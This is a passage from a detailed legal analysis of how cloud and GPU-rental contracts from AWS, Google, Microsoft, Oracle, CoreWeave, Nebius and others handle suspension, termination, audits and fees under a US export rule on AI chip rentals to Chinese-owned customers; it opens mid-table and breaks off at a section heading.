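| Audit of the customer | Can request information about customer content | No general right to inspect records | Records and systems, on 30 days' notice | Compliance audit once a year, on 45 days' notice |
| Monitoring of use | Can investigate suspected violations | Can log and review AI prompts after a suspected violation | Abuse monitoring on some AI services | Continuous, including for illegal acts |
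| Giving customer content to governments | Only when law or a binding order requires it | Only when law requires it | Only when law requires it | Only when law requires it |
| Resale | Banned | Banned | Banned, but customers may offer their own products on the service | Banned without permission |
| Money after a cut-off | Fees may continue during suspension; liability cap of 12 months' fees | Generally no refund; cap of 12 months' fees | Credit for the unused period if regulation is the reason; cap of 12 months' fees | Rest of the order falls due if the customer caused termination by a breach; cap of 12 months' fees |

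### Promises to obey export law

All four companies make customers promise to obey export law, but a violation of § 744.24 may not breach that promise. The rule requires whoever exports or transfers the chips, not the customer renting them, to get a licence. AWS's terms require "each party" to comply with the applicable laws. If a Shanghai company rents 1,000 H100s from AWS in Malaysia and nobody has a licence, AWS may have broken the rule, but the customer may have broken neither the law nor its promise unless it knowingly helped cause the violation.

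According to ConductAtlas' *Export Control Laws must not be breached*, Google bans use "in a manner that breaches, or causes the breach of, Export Control Laws". The Shanghai company would breach that term if its use put Google in violation, even if the company had no licensing duty itself. Google's terms for US government buyers, which the reseller Carahsoft publishes, contain the same words.

Microsoft's terms require customers to comply with government restrictions on end users, end uses and destinations for its products. This wording is probably broad enough, though a customer could argue that it can "comply" only with restrictions addressed to it. Oracle's clause focuses on weapons and on what customers export from the service. It also makes customers solely responsible for export control of their own content.

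These differences probably have little to do with AI chips. Cloud companies have long worried that a customer might store controlled technical data, such as a missile design, on a foreign server or let a foreign employee open it. AWS therefore makes the customer "solely responsible" for how it transfers content and which region it uses, and Google bans work covered by the US rules on military exports. Promises to comply with export rules are also common among companies that don't rent out chips. ConductAtlas found this type of clause on 181 of 352 platforms, including Mixpanel, which sells software for analysing how people use apps.

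AWS's clause goes further by including laws "that apply to a U.S. company". A Malaysian customer may have promised to follow rules that would otherwise bind only US persons, such as BIS's limits on their support for certain AI training. The customer could reply that the clause covers only "applicable" laws, which exclude rules for US persons. AWS could remove the doubt by stating that foreign customers must comply as if they were US companies.

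### Promises about who owns the customer

Of the four providers, only AWS includes a promise about ownership in its standard terms. Its customers guarantee that neither they, nor their financial institutions, nor "any party that owns or controls" either of them, is under sanctions or on any government's list of restricted parties. The clause names BIS's Entity List and the Treasury's main sanctions list. Unlike a promise to obey the law, which concerns conduct, this guarantee can be false on the day the customer signs, before it has used any chips.

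The guarantee covers some companies that BIS's rules currently do not. BIS has suspended the rule extending its list-based controls to affiliates of listed companies, but a subsidiary of an Entity List company still cannot truthfully accept AWS's terms. The clause also sets no minimum shareholding. On a literal reading, a listed company with 2% of the customer's shares "owns" part of the customer, although a court might require something closer to full ownership or control.

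However, the guarantee does not cover the facts that matter under § 744.24. A Beijing retailer that appears on no list can give it truthfully, even though every chip it rents abroad may count towards the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. It is less certain whether groups such as Tencent and Alibaba can do so. They are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, but that list mainly affects US defence contracts, so they can argue that it is not a list of "prohibited or restricted parties".

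AWS chooses which of its companies will sign the contract by the country of the customer's tax registration or, if there is none, usually by its billing address, so it does not need to know where the customer is headquartered. A Beijing group's Singapore subsidiary will normally contract with AWS Singapore, and it does not have to name its parent to do so.

The guarantee is also in the present tense. If a listed company buys the customer a year later, AWS can argue that the guarantee continues for as long as the customer uses the service, while the customer can argue that it only had to be true when given. An express duty to keep it true and report changes would resolve the ambiguity.

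### Who decides that there are grounds to suspend

The most important words in a suspension clause are often those that say who decides whether there are grounds to suspend. AWS may suspend service if it "reasonably determines" that a listed ground exists. In a later dispute, it would have to show that its conclusion was reasonable on the facts it had, not that it was correct. Oracle's standard, "if we believe", is looser. Microsoft may suspend service "during any period of material breach", so it bears more risk if it misjudges the facts.

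In the earlier example, a customer's new majority shareholder has an address in Shenzhen but turns out to be a Canadian fund. AWS could probably suspend the service on the day it learned of the address without breaching the contract, especially if the customer had ignored its questions. If Microsoft did the same, it would be suspending a customer that had broken no promise. Microsoft's Product Terms also allow suspension under the acceptable-use policy, which bans use that the law prohibits, but that too depends on what the customer actually did.

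Google can suspend immediately if it "reasonably believes" that the law requires this, but it can suspend for breach of its use restrictions only if a breach has actually occurred. In a notice to the Shenzhen-linked customer, Google would therefore be safer relying on the legal requirement and citing breach of the export restriction only as an alternative.

AWS can also suspend a customer without alleging a breach, for example if the customer's use "could subject us, our affiliates, or any third party to liability". This covers the Shanghai company that keeps every promise while AWS lacks a licence. AWS can suspend "any portion" of the service, which makes this term better suited than most standard terms to a rule that depends on the number of chips. It could take back 250 of the customer's 1,000 H100s and leave the rest running.

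Most US states still require a provider to exercise such powers in good faith. A provider that used export controls as a pretext for moving scarce chips to a better-paying tenant could be liable, even if the contract let it decide for itself.

### Ending the contract

AWS can terminate immediately in fewer cases than it can suspend immediately. It can terminate at once if the problem that justified suspension cannot be remedied, or if the customer has not remedied it within 30 days. Google made a similar distinction in September 2026. According to the text in ConductAtlas (2026), Google no longer has to give a customer 30 days to cure a material breach if it reasonably determines that a cure is impossible. A breach that arises from the customer's ownership may be impossible to cure, since a customer can stop a forbidden job in an hour but usually cannot change its parent company.

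AWS can also terminate immediately "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities". Because this covers requests as well as legal requirements, an official's letter asking AWS to stop serving a customer could be enough. Google may end the contract if it reasonably believes that continuing would violate the law or that the customer has broken export law.

These rights may not cover the 90-day deadline for existing services, because BIS threatens only to cut off future chip supplies to a data centre that misses it. That loss is probably not "liability", and AWS would not strictly need to stop the services to comply with the law. Its safer course is to terminate without cause, which requires at least 30 days' notice. To finish by 17 February, AWS would have to give notice by 18 January. Google could do the same.

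Microsoft would have more difficulty dropping a Chinese-owned tenant. It can end the agreement without cause on 60 days' notice, but subscriptions the customer has already bought run to the end of their term. A separate regulatory termination clause lets Microsoft withdraw a product in "any country or jurisdiction" where a regulation makes the product hard to offer. Microsoft could argue that the November rule has that effect in Malaysia. But the clause seems designed for withdrawing a product from a market, so it is an awkward basis for dropping one tenant while serving everyone else.

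Oracle's agreement does not let Oracle terminate without cause. However, its force majeure clause expressly covers the denial or cancellation of an export licence, and either party can cancel the affected order if that obstacle lasts more than 30 days. This helps if BIS refuses a licence for the service. It helps less if BIS has not answered by February, because Oracle would have to argue that a pending application is also a government restriction.

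The clause AWS uses to terminate also affects whether the customer can retrieve its data. If AWS terminates without cause, it keeps the customer's content for 30 days and lets customers that have paid their bills retrieve it. The agreement provides no such period when AWS terminates for breach or to comply with the law. A company that has done nothing wrong could therefore lose the saved state of an unfinished training run because a new rule covers its parent company. AWS could usually let such a customer copy its files without giving it further access to AI chips, but the standard terms do not require this.

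### Fees and damages

A suspended AWS customer remains responsible for whatever AWS bills during the suspension, though AWS may choose not to bill. According to ConductAtlas, customers cannot cancel their payment obligations under Google's terms, and Google Cloud (2026) lists a "No Refunds" section among its October 2025 changes. Microsoft is more generous when a subscription is terminated because of regulation. It credits the customer for the unused period, but that credit is the customer's only remedy.

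Oracle has the strongest claim against a customer at fault. If Oracle terminates an order because the customer failed to correct a breach, the customer owes everything still unpaid under the order. A customer that had concealed its Chinese parent company, with two years left on a rental of 1,000 H100s at $2 an hour each, would owe about $35 million. The clause would fill the gap left by the general doctrine of illegality. The customer could argue that this sum is an unenforceable penalty because Oracle can rent the chips to someone else.

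A customer cut off without good reason will struggle to recover much. Suppose AWS wrongly suspends the same 1,000 chips for 30 days and the customer rents replacements at $3 an hour each, which costs it an extra $720,000. The cap of 12 months' fees would allow a claim of up to about $17.5 million, but AWS's agreement separately excludes liability for "unavailability" of the services and for lost profits. A suspended customer also gets no service credits, the small refunds that cloud companies normally give for outages.

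Customers in the European Union that contract with AWS's Luxembourg company have better protection, because the exclusions and the cap do not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer would still have to show that AWS made more than an honest mistake about who owns the customer, but AWS could owe the customer's full loss if it suspended the customer knowing that the grounds were false.

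### What the provider can find out and pass on

Microsoft has the broadest standard audit right of the four. It can send an independent auditor or require a self-audit, and customers must provide the necessary information and system access. Software companies developed such clauses to catch customers using more copies than they had paid for, and Microsoft's remedy for unlicensed use is to make the customer buy the missing licences. But the audit covers compliance with the whole agreement, so it can extend to the export promise. Microsoft must give 30 days' notice and Oracle 45, which is too long when a provider needs to decide within a week whether a tenant is a D:5 company.

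AWS can require information without an audit, but only information "related to Your Content". Content means software, data, images and the results of computation. AWS could therefore ask what program a customer is running on a cluster, but the clause would less clearly cover a demand for the customer's shareholder register. Customers must ensure that the information they provide through AWS's website is accurate and complete, but they have no general duty to answer questions about their owners.

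AWS demands much more of customers who use Outposts, a service that places AWS equipment in the customer's own building. The customer must give AWS staff prompt access to inspect or remove the machines, may not transfer them to anyone, and accepts that they may contain tamper monitoring. AWS does not need such terms in its own data centres because it already controls the hardware there. The Outposts terms show that AWS will demand physical inspection in a standard contract when it thinks the risk justifies it.

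Oracle's agreement permits continuous monitoring to detect illegal acts, but neither monitoring nor billing data reveals who owns an end user. AWS, for example, bans resale but lets customers run services for their own users. Customers are responsible for these end users and must suspend any they find in breach. End users include those who reach the service through another user. The terms therefore cover a Chinese company three steps down the chain, but nobody has to tell AWS its name.

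The standard terms provide little support for regular reports to BIS. AWS promises not to disclose customer content to governments unless the law or a binding order requires it, and normally to tell the customer about such an order. The number of chips a customer rents is not content, and AWS's confidentiality clause protects only AWS's own information, so the contract may allow AWS to disclose usage figures. The Stored Communications Act is the larger obstacle. Specific consent to a monthly report would overcome it, but the standard terms contain nothing like that.

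### Missing terms for chip controls

None of the four standard agreements requires a customer to name its end users, disclose its ultimate parent or say whether it is combining the provider's chips with capacity elsewhere. This makes commercial sense for a public cloud with millions of accounts, since a bakery that hosts its website on AWS should not have to document its ownership. But the same terms can apply to a company asking for several hundred H100s. Separate duties above a certain number of chips could cover such a company without burdening small customers.

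Google's standard terms come closest to covering takeovers. For years they have required a party that comes under new control to notify the other within 30 days, and have allowed the other party to terminate. But if a Beijing group bought a Singapore start-up renting 800 H100s, Google could serve a company with a parent in a D:5 country for almost a month before the notice was due. The other three companies restrict assignment, which is the transfer of the contract to someone else. This usually does not cover a takeover, because the start-up remains the customer when its shares are sold.

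No agreement sets a cap in chips or TPP. As a practical substitute, the providers limit how much of a scarce resource each account can use, and customers must ask for more. AWS requires customers to be truthful in those requests, so it could make an ownership chart a condition of raising the limit. This works as a denial clause, but it is less reliable as a permanent ceiling because a company can hold several accounts under different email addresses, and the limits were not designed to add up TPP across linked data centres.

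Moving a customer's work to a separate site may also be difficult. AWS promises to keep content in the region the customer chose unless the law or a binding order requires a move. That exception would probably not apply if AWS moved its D:5 customers to a separate data centre only to simplify its count.

A provider can make up for many of these omissions by asking customers questions anyway and giving 30 days' notice of termination to those that refuse to answer. This gives AWS and Google considerable leverage, but they still have to decide when to start asking. The leverage also depends on the right to terminate without cause, which large customers often negotiate away.

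The companies already restrict particular workloads. AWS bans cryptocurrency mining, and Google and Microsoft allow it only with prior written approval. A similar clause could require approval before a customer trains an AI model for a D:5 company. Enforcing it would be harder, because a provider can recognise mining from its pattern of use but can't tell from usage who will own a model.

### Changes since the November rule

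As of early December 2026, none of the four companies was known to have changed its standard terms in response to the November rule. The latest dated versions of AWS's and Google's terms are from August and October, and ConductAtlas' dated captures of both end before 19 November, so these records would not show a change made in the last two weeks of November.

Earlier changes in 2026 had little to do with chips. In October, Google extended its restrictions, including the export ban, to "AI Agents", programs that carry out tasks for a customer. It also removed "re-export" from the opening words of its definition of export-control laws, which probably makes little practical difference as long as the definition includes the EAR, which cover reexports. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026) describes no revision up to June as concerning export control.

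Both companies could change their terms quickly. AWS can change its agreement by posting a new version, which takes effect at once unless an email to customers gives another date. Google (2026) filed terms on the British government's purchasing site under which changes required by law also take effect immediately. AWS would still be wise to email customers, because in 2007 a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that a telephone company could not bind an existing customer to new terms merely by posting them on its website. A new duty to disclose owners would be easier to enforce if the provider could show that the customer had received the new terms and continued to use the service.

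### Parler v. Amazon Web Services

In January 2021, a federal court in Seattle considered AWS's power to cut off a customer immediately, in a case brought by the social network Parler. The case involved the kind of clause a provider would use against a suspected D:5 company, although it had nothing to do with export control.

On 9 January, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend Parler's account the following night. AWS said it had, over the previous weeks, sent Parler 98 examples of posts encouraging violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such posts. Parler sued on 11 January and asked the court to order AWS to restore the service while the case continued. It alleged that AWS had breached the contract, interfered with Parler's business and conspired to help Twitter, a competitor of Parler.

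The contract between Parler and AWS let either party terminate for a material breach only if the other had failed to correct it within 30 days. In its contract claim, Parler argued that AWS had in effect terminated the contract with little more than a day's notice. AWS replied that it had only suspended the account, and that other clauses allowed it to act immediately.

Judge Barbara Rothstein refused the injunction on 21 January. She pointed out that the clause directly after the one Parler relied on let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend, and AWS could suspend if it determined that Parler was in breach. It therefore did not matter whether AWS had suspended the account or terminated the contract, because neither required giving Parler time to correct the breach. Parler had not denied that it was in breach when AWS acted, so it had not shown that it was likely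 to win.

A party seeking a preliminary injunction must normally also show that it will suffer irreparable harm, that the balance of hardship favours it and that an injunction serves the public interest. Parler said it faced ruin, but the judge gave this less weight because Parler accepted that damages could compensate for much of the harm. She also rejected the idea that the public interest required AWS to host violent posts. Parler stayed offline for about five weeks until it returned with another provider. A company that loses 1,000 H100s in the middle of a training run could face a similar wait, whatever a court later decides.

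The ruling supports a provider that suspends a customer before litigating the dispute, but a district court's decision does not bind other courts, and this one was preliminary. The judge decided within ten days, on limited evidence, what was likely to happen at trial. That case never went to trial because Parler withdrew it in March 2021 and sued again in state court.

AWS's position was also unusually easy because the breach was undisputed and anyone could read the posts. A customer accused of having a hidden Chinese parent would probably deny it and produce documents, and a court would then have to examine AWS's determination much more closely. AWS would have a better case if it had recorded the warning signs and asked the customer about them before acting.

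AWS's current terms are less favourable to it than those the judge applied. AWS must now "reasonably determine" that there is a material breach, whereas the old agreement required only that it "determine" that there was a breach. A right to suspend also no longer automatically gives AWS a right to terminate, so Parler's argument for time to correct its breach would be stronger today against termination, though not against suspension. AWS's list of changes does not mention this narrowing, and describes several revisions since 2021 mainly as making the agreement easier to read.

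Today, a similar dispute might never produce a public judgment. AWS's agreement requires arbitration under American rules for most claims by customers of its US and Singapore companies. Customers of AWS Malaysia must arbitrate in Singapore and keep the case confidential. An arbitrator can order AWS to restore a service, but other providers and customers may never learn how the arbitrator interpreted the clause.

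## The contracts of specialist GPU rental companies

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia chips, signed a *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI in May 2025. The agreement bars CoreWeave from suspending service "at any time for any reason", with a few exceptions that do not include a suspected export-control violation. AWS's standard terms, by contrast, allowed immediate suspension, so AWS could take Parler offline at about a day's notice.

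Smaller customers of GPU rental companies usually accept published terms online, and those terms often give the provider even more power than AWS has. Large customers negotiate their own contracts, which tend to remove that power.

### Why large customers get different terms

A public cloud can usually give a departing customer's machines to someone else within hours. But a GPU rental company may order thousands of chips for one customer, borrow much of the money to do so, and build the network to that customer's design. The company therefore wants a contract that the customer can't leave, while the customer wants one that prevents the company from cutting off its service.

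CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus reported that take-or-pay contracts brought in 96% of its revenue in 2024, and that customers typically prepaid 15% to 25% of a contract's value. A customer that has prepaid part of a multi-year contract has good reason to resist a clause that lets the provider suspend service on suspicion. The growth of inference, the running of finished models for users, gives customers more reason to resist, because suspending inference takes a product away from its users, while a training run can restart from its last saved state. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes inference as the source of AI's economic returns.

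The provider also sees less of what the customer does. OpenAI rents bare-metal servers from CoreWeave, and under section 4(d) of their contract CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to assess OpenAI's data for legal requirements. Section 4(i) lets CoreWeave collect statistics only on its own performance, such as uptime and capacity utilisation, and these must not reveal confidential information. CoreWeave can measure how busy the chips are, but it might breach the contract if it tried to work out from network traffic whether OpenAI was training a model.

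### What the contracts allow

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta gives CoreWeave somewhat more discretion than the OpenAI contract does. The table compares both contracts with the published terms of Nebius and San Francisco Compute. Nebius, an Amsterdam company that split from the Russian internet group Yandex in 2024, updated its terms on 22 October 2026. San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025) govern an online marketplace for GPU time.

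| | CoreWeave–OpenAI | CoreWeave–Meta | Nebius | San Francisco Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export and sanctions promises | Obey all laws (3(c)); obey sanctions and be on no US list (7(a)) | Obey all laws (14(a)); obey sanctions and be on no US list (14(b)) | Obey the EAR and sanctions (20.7); no listed owner (3.2(h)) | Service subject to the EAR and sanctions (3.6); no listed owner (9.4) |
| Suspension | Binding orders or demands, agreed outages, force majeure (2(d)); non-payment (11(a)) | Emergency maintenance, security, government demands (2(d)); non-payment (12(a)) | Breach or legal duty, "reasonably determined or suspected" (7.10) | Reasonable belief in a breach; legal duty; risk to a supplier contract (7.5) |
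| Termination by provider | Uncorrected material breach or insolvency (10(b)), but not for unlawful use (9(c)) | Uncorrected material breach or insolvency (11(b)) | Immediate for breach, sanctions or legal need (16.5); 30 days without cause (16.7) | Immediate for breach or at a government's request; otherwise 10 days (8.1) |
| Resale | Only if both agree (3(c)) | Only with written approval (3(c)) | Only with written consent (4.1.7) | Unused time, on the marketplace, with permission (3.4) |
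| Monitoring and inspection | Performance statistics (4(i)) | Statistics on customer's use (6(c)) | Documents within five days (10.2.3) | Use and customer data (7.4) |

#### CoreWeave's negotiated contracts

Since OpenAI is an American company, § 744.24 does not restrict its use of the chips. The contract is still relevant because other large customers, including some with Chinese parent companies, may ask for similar protection.

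Under section 2(d), CoreWeave may suspend service to obey "a legally binding demand from a regulatory agency". A letter from BIS ordering CoreWeave to stop would qualify. Section 744.24 probably would not, because it is a general regulation that leaves each company to decide whether it needs a licence. If it does not, CoreWeave would have to rely on the force majeure exception, which also has problems.

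Under section 9(c), if the customer uses the service unlawfully, CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, and it "shall not have the right to terminate" for such use. If a customer with the same terms let a Shanghai group use its cluster in violation of US law, CoreWeave could try to recover its losses, without the contract's usual liability cap, but could not end the contract on that ground. It might argue that the customer had also given false information about itself or its users, a separate breach under section 7(a), but the customer would still have time to correct that breach.

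Termination would not immediately stop the service either, because section 10(e) requires CoreWeave to keep supplying the customer for a transition period after either party terminates "for any reason". This gives the customer time to move its models, but an export-control cut-off would need an exception.

Both CoreWeave contracts forbid the customer to "sell, export, reexport, transfer" or divert the service in violation of the Treasury's sanctions. The wording resembles that of the EAR, but the contracts cover the EAR only through the general promise to obey the law, which has the same weakness as AWS's. OpenAI makes its promises "continuously", which gives them one advantage over AWS's clause on ownership. If one of them becomes false after signing, CoreWeave does not have to argue about when it had to be true.

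The resale ban also leaves a gap. OpenAI may use the chips to provide services to its own customers, and the ban does not cover the "Customer Environment", which is whatever the customer builds on the servers. A customer that split its cluster into virtual machines and rented them out could argue that it was selling its own environment rather than reselling CoreWeave's service.

#### Published terms

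Nebius can act much faster, terminating service in less than two weeks. Suppose it learns that a customer may have given a false parent company on its sign-up form. Under section 10.2.3, Nebius can request documents and suspend service if none arrive within five days. It can then terminate if the suspension has lasted more than seven days and the customer still hasn't corrected the breach. For a customer with a reserved cluster, the order form may override these terms.

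Nebius has a clause that would work for companies from D:5 countries, but it covers only Russia and Belarus. Section 20.8 excludes customers whose ultimate owners are in either country, requires immediate notice of a change in ownership, and lets Nebius terminate if it "reasonably determines" that the customer's assurance about its ownership is untrue. Nebius's terms have no equivalent clause for China. A Beijing retailer that is on no restricted-party list can truthfully accept those terms, as well as San Francisco Compute's.

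Among these contracts, the terms of a smaller provider, the Swiss cloud company Exoscale, match the chip rules most closely. Customers who want certain Nvidia GPUs must accept Exoscale's *End User Certificate GPU* (2025). Under section 8, they certify that neither their headquarters nor their parent companies are in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, and they must report any change. Section 6 allows "reasonable audits of compliance evidence" and lets Exoscale suspend service where a licence "appears required". Section 4 forbids customers from sharing access without written consent.

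The certificate also wrongly describes remote access to GPUs as an export under US law. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that it is not, and has not since said otherwise. The error does not make the customer's promises unenforceable, because companies can agree to more than the law requires, but it makes the certificate much stricter than § 744.24. Under the certificate, a Saudi company could not rent even one covered GPU, while § 744.24 would let a Chinese company rent several hundred.

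Other published terms are narrower. GMI Cloud's *Sanctions and Export Control Compliance Policy* (2026) extends the customer's promises to the customer's subcontractors and end users, but gives GMI Cloud no right to audit, suspend or demand reports. Any such rights would have to come from its other contract terms. GPUhub's *Custom Instance Agreement* treats refusing an inspection, or withholding IP addresses and domain names, as a violation, but nearby terms about VPNs and network regulators suggest that the company wrote these rules for internet regulation rather than chip controls.

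### What it costs to cut off a customer

Consider again a customer that reserves 1,000 H100s for three years at $2 per GPU-hour, for a total of $52.6 million. It prepays 20%, or $10.5 million, and the provider credits the prepayment evenly against its bills. The provider cuts it off after one year.

That leaves $35.0 million of the commitment. The customer's unused prepayment covers $7.0 million of this, so $28.0 million is still unpaid.

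If the chips stand idle for three months and the provider then rents them out for the other 21 at $1.80 an hour, it loses $4.4 million from the idle months and $3.1 million from the lower price, or about $7.4 million in total, ignoring the electricity it saves. The customer has to pay $2.50 an hour for replacement chips, an extra $8.8 million over two years.

| Millions of dollars | Customer's breach | Change in law, nobody at fault | Provider's free choice |
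|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid commitment at cut-off | 28.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Refund of unused prepayment | 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Further payment by customer, after new rent | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Provider's loss from idle chips and lower rent | 7.4, which the customer covers | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Provider's payment for replacement chips | 0 | 0 | 0 or 8.8 |
| Provider's final loss | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 or 16.2 |

The first column follows section 11(c) of the Meta contract. If CoreWeave terminates because of the customer's breach, the customer owes all remaining fees immediately, but CoreWeave must deduct what it earns by renting or selling the reserved servers. The provider in the example keeps the unused $7.0 million of the prepayment and can demand the other $28.0 million at once. After it credits the new rent, its claim beyond the prepayment falls to about $0.4 million. The deduction also makes the clause harder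 for the customer to challenge as a penalty.

CoreWeave's published *Terms of Service* (2022) use a different formula. CoreWeave refunds the unused part of the customer's payment, minus the extra amount that past use would have cost at its on-demand rate. At an assumed on-demand rate of $3, that deduction would be $8.8 million for the first year, which would use up the entire refund. The result in this example is almost the same, but the penalty grows with the customer's past use, so it would be largest for a customer cut off in its last month, when the provider's loss is smallest.

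The second column assumes a clause that releases both sides from the contract and requires the provider to refund the unused prepayment. The provider then bears the cost of the idle chips, and the customer bears the cost of replacing them.

In the third column, the lower figure follows section 16.7 of Nebius's terms, under which Nebius refunds the unused prepayment and pays no compensation. It assumes the provider gave notice 30 days before the end of the year. The higher figure applies if the customer has negotiated a right to the cost of replacement chips. A provider that stopped without the right to might owe a similar amount in damages, subject to any cap on its liability.

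Each side has a reason to argue about the ground for termination, because the provider is $7.4 million better off if the customer breached the contract than if the law changed. A customer that concealed its Chinese parent will say that the new rule caused the cut-off, and a provider that wants to avoid a refund may look for a breach. The contract can reduce such disputes by stating which ground applies when a new rule ends the service and the customer has also given false information.

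Some providers have a buyer for idle capacity. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) reports that Nvidia must buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use, through 2032. Meta made a similar commitment to Nebius in March 2026, covering up to $15 billion of capacity in certain new clusters over five years. These agreements reduce what a provider loses by terminating a customer. They may help less during a suspension, because the chips are still reserved for the suspended customer and the provider may be unable to sell their capacity to anyone else.

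### When a new rule excuses the provider

Two types of clause can cover a rule introduced after signing. A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event outside its control prevents it from performing. A change-in-law clause specifically covers new legislation or regulation, and it can also apply when performance is still possible but has become more expensive or risky. This difference matters for the February deadline for existing services, because a provider that misses it does not necessarily break the law.

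The unredacted text of the OpenAI contract has no change-in-law clause. Its force majeure clause, section 13(c), covers "government actions or restrictions", but a customer with the same terms could object to a cut-off under § 744.24 on several grounds.

The customer could argue that the rule was foreseeable, since the clause refers to government action "or any other similar unforeseeable event". It could also argue that CoreWeave fails another condition of the clause because it could "reasonably" have circumvented the obstacle, either by applying for a licence or by offering the customer chips in Virginia, where § 744.24 does not apply. The Virginia argument would be strong if CoreWeave had spare chips there and the customer's data could lawfully be moved.

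If the clause applies, the customer stops paying. After 30 days the customer may terminate and recover its unused prepayment, but section 13(c) gives CoreWeave no matching right to terminate. In the example, a customer that chose not to terminate could cost the provider $1.46 million a month by leaving 1,000 chips reserved but unpaid for. The provider would have to negotiate an end to the contract or persuade a court that it had ended on other grounds.

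Nebius's version favours the provider more. It includes "mandatory compliance with any law", and either party can terminate after a month. But section 20.9 also requires a notice with "official documents certifying" the event. Nebius could attach the published regulation, though BIS does not normally certify that a regulation applies to a particular customer. A customer that disputed the number of chips or the location of its parent's headquarters could therefore argue that the notice did not prove the regulation applied to it.

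Neither clause clearly covers a provider that stops service only to protect its supply of chips, but other published terms come closer. Under section 16.8, Nebius can terminate immediately if a technology partner requires it to change how it provides the service. San Francisco Compute can suspend a customer to avoid breaching a contract with one of its own suppliers. If Nvidia or a server maker made its next delivery conditional on the provider serving no D:5 companies, either term might justify a cut-off that US law did not strictly require.

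### When the provider needs its lender's consent

A GPU rental company often borrows through a subsidiary that owns the chips and receives the customer's payments. The lender takes security over the chips, the bank accounts and the rental contract. If the company fails to repay, the lender can sell the chips or collect the rent itself.

The CoreWeave documents show how closely a loan can depend on one customer. A CoreWeave loan agreement reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, a financial-data site, names a March 2025 contract with OpenAI. The contract discussed here, from May 2025, lets CoreWeave tell institutional lenders about the deal if those lenders are "necessary" for it to provide the service and have agreed to keep the deal confidential.

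Loans of this kind normally forbid the borrower to terminate, amend or waive rights under the main customer contract without the lender's consent. A provider that is entitled to cut off its customer may therefore default on its loan by doing so. If several banks share the loan, getting a majority to agree can take weeks. Even a short suspension can risk breaching the loan if it requires income to stay above a set multiple of debt payments.

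Suppose the provider in the example owes its lender $900,000 a month. Over the three idle months, it must pay the lender $2.7 million, and a change-in-law clause also requires it to return $7.0 million to the customer. This gives the provider a strong incentive to believe the customer's explanation about the shareholder in Shenzhen.

Lenders have reasons to let a provider cut off a customer, because a serious export-control violation can make the chips hard to service or sell. But waiting for a lender's consent takes too long when the provider must suspend service the same day. The lender can instead use the loan agreement to consent in advance to any suspension that the provider reasonably believes export law requires, and the agreement can treat the lost income separately.

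The lender may also want a direct agreement with the customer, which typically requires the customer to notify the lender before terminating and give it time to correct the provider's breach. The agreement should not require service to continue while the lender decides. If the lender takes over chips in a foreign country and sells them to a new operator, the sale can be a transfer (in-country), so the lender may need a licence to enforce its security.

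### Marketplaces and negotiated contracts

San Francisco Compute's customers buy GPU time much as investors buy shares. A customer opens an account, deposits money and places an order specifying the number of servers, the dates and the region. With permission, the customer can resell time it does not need.

The marketplace may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the terms, and the customer "shall remain liable for the payment of all fees". It can also monitor the customer's data and use of the service to check compliance. Resale through the marketplace is easier to control than a private sublet, because the next buyer also needs an account and has to make the same promises about sanctions and ownership.

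San Francisco Compute's terms are weak on customer information. The company expressly gives no warranty about the "identity, character or conduct" of customers. Customers must provide accurate login details and complete an application, but they do not have to name their ultimate parent. RunPod, another self-service provider, partly addresses repeat offenders. ConductAtlas' *Ban on Re-Registration After Termination* records that a customer whose account RunPod has suspended or terminated may not open a new one. ConductAtlas' *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance* adds that a false sanctions promise is a ground for suspension and termination.

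Under a negotiated contract, the provider usually knows much more about who the customer is, because it has met the customer's executives, checked the customer's finances and probably shown the deal to a lender. But the provider may be unable to act on a warning sign until it can prove a breach or produce a government order.

CoreWeave's published terms differ from those it agreed with OpenAI. The published terms let CoreWeave "access, read, preserve, and disclose any information" it reasonably believes necessary to enforce them or answer a valid government request. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) also reserves the right to act against uses it does not specifically describe. For OpenAI, CoreWeave accepted a fixed copy of its acceptable-use policy and gave up the right to terminate for violations of it.

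A negotiated contract also makes it harder for the provider to give BIS information. Section 6(d) of the OpenAI contract permits disclosures that the law requires. But applying for a licence is arguably voluntary, since CoreWeave could stop the service instead, so it might need the customer's consent to include confidential details in the application. Meta's contract lets CoreWeave collect statistics about Meta's use of the service, but CoreWeave may not use them in a form that identifies Meta.

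### What company filings disclose

US securities rules require listed companies to describe their main risks and to file contracts on which their business substantially depends. The risk sections usually warn in general terms that new export controls might restrict chip supplies, foreign expansion or sales to certain customers. They rarely include how many contracts allow the company to suspend a customer on suspicion, or who pays if it does, so the filed contracts are a more useful source on these terms.

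However, companies may remove details that are not material to investors and that they treat as confidential. CoreWeave replaced such passages in the OpenAI contract with asterisks. The missing details include how long a party has to correct a breach, the cap on liability and the claims that the customer's indemnity covers. CoreWeave must keep serving the customer during a transition period after termination, but the length of that period is also redacted.

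Under section 13(e), the order forms, which set out the chips, prices and dates, take priority over the main agreement. One of them could contain an export-control clause that changes much of the analysis above. CoreWeave also needs OpenAI's consent, which OpenAI may not unreasonably withhold, before filing the contract's terms with a regulator, so OpenAI can influence what investors see.

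## Chips rented to Chinese companies through third countries

News investigations have found two Chinese companies behind large rentals of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, outside China. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips in Indonesia. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, reportedly contracted for a large share of the 15,000 chips planned for Japan and Australia. None of the rental contracts is public, so their terms are known only from news reports and one provider's stock-exchange notices.

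### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

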